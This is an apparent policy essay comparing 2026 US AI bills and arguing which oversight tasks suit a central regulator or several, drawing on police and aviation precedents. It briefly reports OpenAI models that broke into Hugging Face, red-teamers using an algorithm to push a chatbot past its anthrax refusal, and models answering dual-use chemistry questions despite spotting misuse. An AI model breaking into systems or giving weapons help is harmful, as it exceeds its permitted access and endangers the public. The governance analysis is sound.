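Two House proposals in November would make federal rules a floor. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, dated 19 November, leaves stronger state rules in place. A rival plan, the SAFE AI Act, came out the same day from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three released a full draft on 2 December, according to a statement from Beyer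 carried by Targeted News Service.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two proposals with the MONITOR Act, a new bill from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. The table shows how each House and Senate proposal would affect the Illinois audit, where the effect is clear.

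| Proposal | Illinois's yearly audit | Who would evaluate models |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Suspended for three years | Licensed private auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced in July) | Displaced with no end date | Private auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (revised, November) | Stays, if stricter than the federal rule | Private auditors |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December) | Stays, if stricter than the federal rule | Government staff inside the companies |
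| MONITOR Act (introduced by early December) | Stays, if stricter than the federal rule | Private auditors, with federal approval before release |

How strict a federal floor is matters as much as whether one exists. Hashim and colleagues point out that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so states that wanted them would still have to set their own. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Most of its duties would start only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Because the bill is a floor, state laws would continue to apply in the meantime. If it were a ceiling that took effect immediately, stricter state laws would stop applying a year and a half before most of the federal duties began.

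Trahan may have lost her Republican partner by dropping the ceiling. She says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revised bill. Obernolte has had more success with a separate measure that would establish CAISI, the federal testing centre, in law without settling what states may do. A House committee approved it in June, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

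Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. It would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. The White House has asked for a national standard that replaces state laws.

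## Which oversight tasks suit one authority and which suit many

Each of the bills before Congress would give a new regulator some tasks and leave others where they are. Towns divided police work in much the same way, keeping their own patrols but sending evidence to a shared laboratory. Whether separate or shared services worked better depended on the task.

| Condition | What worked in cities | Strength of the evidence |
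|---|---|---|
| Labour-intensive work with visible results and local effects, such as patrol | Small and medium-sized units | Strong against the claim that bigger is better, moderate for the claim that smaller is |
| Costly equipment or specialist staff, as in crime laboratories | One producer serving many units | Moderate: a survey of 80 metropolitan areas |
| Running councils and head offices | Larger units | Strong: Denmark's compulsory mergers and a review of 31 studies |
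| Other municipal services, such as schools | Size made little difference | Strong on cost, thinner on quality |
| Effects that cross boundaries, such as smog | Larger units or joint bodies | Weak to moderate: single cases and correlations |
| Planning for a whole region, as in transport | Joint bodies | Weak: correlations |

The best evidence from cities shows that mergers save money on administration, but hardly anyone wants a single AI regulator for that reason. The argument for central control of AI is mostly about harm that crosses borders, where the evidence from cities is weakest.

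Patrol also met several favourable conditions at once, so we can't tell from the police studies which mattered most. Whitaker and colleagues suspected that personal contact was important. In St. Louis, the share of residents who knew a police officer was above average in 56 per cent of the neighbourhoods with the smallest forces, but in only 27 per cent of those with the largest. If they were right, small AI regulators may not have the same advantage, because few people will ever meet one.

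### How AI regulation differs from a city service

Police patrols provide a service that most residents want more of, whereas an AI regulator restrains the companies that deal with it every day. Judging the regulator by those companies' satisfaction would be like judging a police force by interviewing the drivers it stopped. The banks rated by the most lenient examiners were presumably the most satisfied, but more of them failed.

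AI oversight also differs from policing in that a handful of frontier developers deal with authorities all over the world, while a metropolitan area has many thousands of households, each with one local police force. This gives a developer some choice about whom to cooperate with. In the months before August 2026, the EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile offered Mythos to a different EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA. The Commission can now demand access, even to a model's source code, and fine a provider that refuses, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

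Having so few developers also makes central testing more practical, since one good laboratory could examine every frontier model.

The most serious difference is that some harms from AI could be irreversible, and policy experiments are useful only if the people running them can survive a bad result. If a hospital finds that a prediction tool misses sick patients, it can switch the tool off and other hospitals can learn from its mistake. But nobody can recall an engineered virus, or a model once people have downloaded its published weights (the numbers that make it work).

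In a related problem from 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so one careless owner can flood everybody.

Suppose ten countries each supervise only the developers in their own territory, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of allowing a disaster. If a disaster harms only the country that allowed it, each person's risk is 1 per cent. If it harms the whole world, everyone's risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If a second country also checks each developer and prevents half of the disasters the first would have allowed, everyone's risk falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 per cent.

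Dividing regulators by territory therefore increases the danger from harms that spread, while letting their authority overlap reduces it. Both arrangements are fragmented, so the number of regulators is a poor indicator of safety. A single world regulator would eliminate weakly regulated territories, but nobody else could correct its serious mistakes.

### Five tasks compared

Regulators of AI do at least five different jobs, and the conditions differ for each.

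| Task | How far harm spreads | Expertise | Speed needed | Can the public judge the work? | Can companies move to escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the most capable models | Worldwide | Very scarce | Weeks, before release | Hardly | Yes, if the duty depends on where they train |
| Incident reports and emergency halts | Often across borders | Scarce | Hours or days | Only afterwards | Partly: a halt on sales leaves use abroad untouched |
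| Rules for medicine, lending and hiring | Mostly the people being treated or assessed | Sector knowledge is common, AI knowledge less so | Months | Partly | Rarely, since hospitals and employers stay near the people they serve |
| Consumer complaints and enforcement | One customer, or everyone who uses the product | Fairly common | Weeks or months | Fairly well | Rarely, if the law applies where customers live |
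| Government's own use | People under that government | Moderate | Varies | Through courts and public records | No |

### Testing the most capable models

AI testing, like crime laboratory work, suits one authority better than many because it needs computing power, security and people with rare skills. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm they had designed.

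Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded of the three main public testing bodies. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

The American centre, CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has much less funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The think tank IFP counted about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, including part of a loan from another government fund, and estimated that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to establish the centre in law, said it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's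 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the total at 71 for the two units that regulate AI and oversee the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

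Recruitment problems are better evidence that experts are scarce than small budgets, which Congress could increase. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had attracted some leading researchers but still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. One of the safety unit's early recruits came from the British institute and another from Google, and the British institute has hired from Google and OpenAI. Governments that create more testing bodies may therefore be moving the same people around. Cihon and colleagues made this objection to fragmented international bodies in 2020, noting that each must pay separately for machine-learning experts, who are in high demand.

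A government can share expertise without giving up authority, as towns did when they sent evidence to a state laboratory. CAISSI chose chemistry as a subject and then worked with Scale AI to develop a test called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use.

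Scale's head of policy said the government still had to analyse the results and make the decisions. The government also needs to check the test itself, because Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025 and the government might want to examine Meta's models.

These arguments favour one well-equipped laboratory over fifty small ones, but CAISSI's recent history shows the danger of having only one. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter with questions about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. By November the centre had stopped publishing them, and its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would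 move there. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared that officials would soften findings to suit the industry.

Parliament has also struggled to scrutinize the British institute. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet the institute's staff and waited almost two months for confirmation. If legislators find it this hard to assess a testing body, voters have little chance of doing so, and they can't discipline a bad one as residents might discipline a bad police force. Another laboratory can, so the most sensible arrangement is a few strong laboratories under different governments, each able to test the same models and publish what it finds. They would share methods, but at least one should develop some of its own.

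### Incident reports and emergency halts

Incident reports are most useful when collected in one place, because an event that looks minor to one authority may be the fifth of its kind. At present, authorities can learn of an incident late or by accident. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that Brussels had learned "from a corporate blog" about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

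One body can collect safety reports while another punishes violations. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots send their reports to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly, which makes pilots more willing to admit mistakes. AI developers have more to lose from a damaging report than pilots do, so voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough. A separate body could still encourage their engineers to report near misses that the law does not cover.

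An international body would collect the most information. Finland and Norway have proposed one to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed the proposal, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU supports it, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes international regulation of AI.

Several authorities may need the power to halt a product, because delay can be fatal. In March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the model the next day, and the EU did so the day after that. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the model, grounded it a day after the EU. If the FAA had been the only authority able to ground the aircraft, airlines in China and the EU would have kept flying it for longer.

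But flights also took longer to resume, because each authority had to be satisfied. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Trade tension between the United States and China may have contributed to that delay. A sensible rule for AI would let any of several authorities order a short halt and make one of them responsible for deciding quickly whether to extend it.

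A halt also needs a technical means to carry it out. Banning sales in one country would not stop an AI agent already running on servers in another. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face incident became public. The bill would require developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train to be able to slow them or shut them down. Such a requirement works best as a common minimum, because an authority that orders a halt depends on the developer having already built the switch.

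### Medicine, lending and hiring

The harm from a particular use of AI usually falls on a patient, borrower or applicant whom some regulator already protects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires American lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. A lender cannot meet that requirement by saying that its model is too complicated to explain. The people who enforce such laws know how to recognize a bad loan decision, and they can hire or borrow the AI expertise they lack.

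This does not mean each town should write its own rules, since hospitals in different states can face the same problems with the same device. The comparison with patrol is also weaker here because residents can tell whether a patrol car came, but a rejected job applicant cannot see how the software scored everyone else. New York City relied on applicants to complain about hiring software and received few complaints.

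Shared software can also spread a local error. If every large employer in a city buys the same screening tool, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2021 mathematical model that employers can end up with worse hires overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. A regulator that examines one employer at a time would miss these effects. Sector regulators suit the task best, provided that someone compares results across employers and passes on what the testing laboratories learn about the underlying models.

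### Complaints and enforcement

Handling complaints is much like patrol. It takes many people, local offices can be easier to reach, and customers know whether anyone helped them. An enforcement case also needs less technical knowledge than testing an AI model for weapons expertise. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI over its marketing have to prove that it misled customers, as their offices have done in cases about many other products.

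Complaint records are better kept in one place. Since 1997 the FTC has run Consumer Sentinel, a database where federal, state and local investigators can search complaints from across the country. An investigator who might dismiss a single complaint about a chatbot as a misunderstanding would be justified in investigating 400 from 30 states. Each office can still decide for itself whether to sue, so one may pursue a complaint that another neglects.

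The EU's AI Office has opened separate complaint channels for the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. Companies in the last group could be especially useful to a regulator because they may notice a fault before the public does. The developer can't fire them for reporting it, as it could an employee, but it might cut off their access to the model, so they need some protection too.

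### Government's own use

A government that uses AI can decline to regulate itself, although it cannot move to escape regulation. The people affected often have no alternative, since they cannot choose a different tax office or welfare department. Outside supervision is therefore more important, because the government does not face the competitive pressure that a company does.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without it. From 2015 the government checked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, which produced debts that many of them did not owe. The method was simple arithmetic, not AI. In 2017 a member of an administrative tribunal ruled that it had no proper legal basis. An appeal would have led to a public test of the scheme, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method for other people. It stopped only in late 2019,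 when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court, and by then it had pursued more than 400,000 people.

Claimants could appeal throughout, but a ruling for one did not help the others. An overseer of government AI therefore needs the power to examine a whole system and publish its findings. In a federal country, each level of government can have its own overseer, since the harm mostly stays within that level. It matters more that the overseer does not answer to the department it examines. In the EU, for example, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is separate from the Commission, supervises the EU institutions' own AI.

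### The case for a national AI agency

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. The lawyer Andrew Tutt had argued in 2017 for what he called an FDA for algorithms.

The best argument for a single agency is that no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model, so each would have to find the same flaw separately or hope that another did. One agency could employ scarce experts together and give them enough work to keep their skills current. Christoph adds that central enforcement of the EU's rules on these models avoids the delays seen in enforcing its privacy law.

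Critics object that AI, which ranges from chatbots to weapons, is too varied for one agency. Cihon and colleagues found this objection important but "not entirely convincing", since energy and the environment also have vague boundaries, yet governments have ministries for both. They were discussing an international body, but their reply applies at least as well to a national one.

A single agency would still have to coordinate its own teams, and putting them under one head may not make them share information. The European Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, and ChatGPT now falls under both. In an analysis summarised in Uuk's newsletter, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

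### The case for sector regulators

At the hearing where Altman proposed his agency, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Besides bringing expertise, a medical regulator can weigh a diagnostic tool's mistakes against those of the doctors it would assist, and against the harm to patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. An AI agency would mainly see the tool's mistakes and be blamed only for those, so it might reject a tool that was imperfect but better than the alternative.

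Sector rules are also harder to escape by relabelling a product. If one bank discriminates using AI and another using a simple points system, a lending regulator can treat them alike. If a separate agency regulated whatever counted as AI, the two banks would have different regulators, and each bank would have a reason to describe its software in the way that got it the more lenient one.

These arguments are persuasive for AI used in lending or medical scans, where someone can compare it with whatever it replaces. They barely apply to an unreleased model that might help a novice make a weapon, because it has no ordinary product to be compared with and no sector regulator oversees it. A national agency is best suited to overseeing such models. It could test the most capable ones, receive incident reports about them and set minimum standards for shutting them down. Sector regulators are better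 placed to decide how hospitals, lenders and employers may use AI. State attorneys general and other local enforcers can handle complaints alongside both.

One agency can test AI models while another punishes developers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the British institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The institute depends on companies' goodwill for early access to their models, and companies might share less if its staff could fine them. A law guaranteeing access would make goodwill less important, though engineers may still speak more freely to someone who cannot punish their employer.

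Creating any new agency takes time. When Britain's new government disbanded its science and technology department in 2026 and moved the work to a larger business department, members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to the AI Security Institute. One of them, Lionel Tarassenko, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported. Danish municipalities could absorb the disruption of a merger because schools and nursing homes changed little in the meantime. A government that wants a central AI agency would do better to build it around a working laboratory and keep that laboratory running while lawyers set up the rest of the agency.
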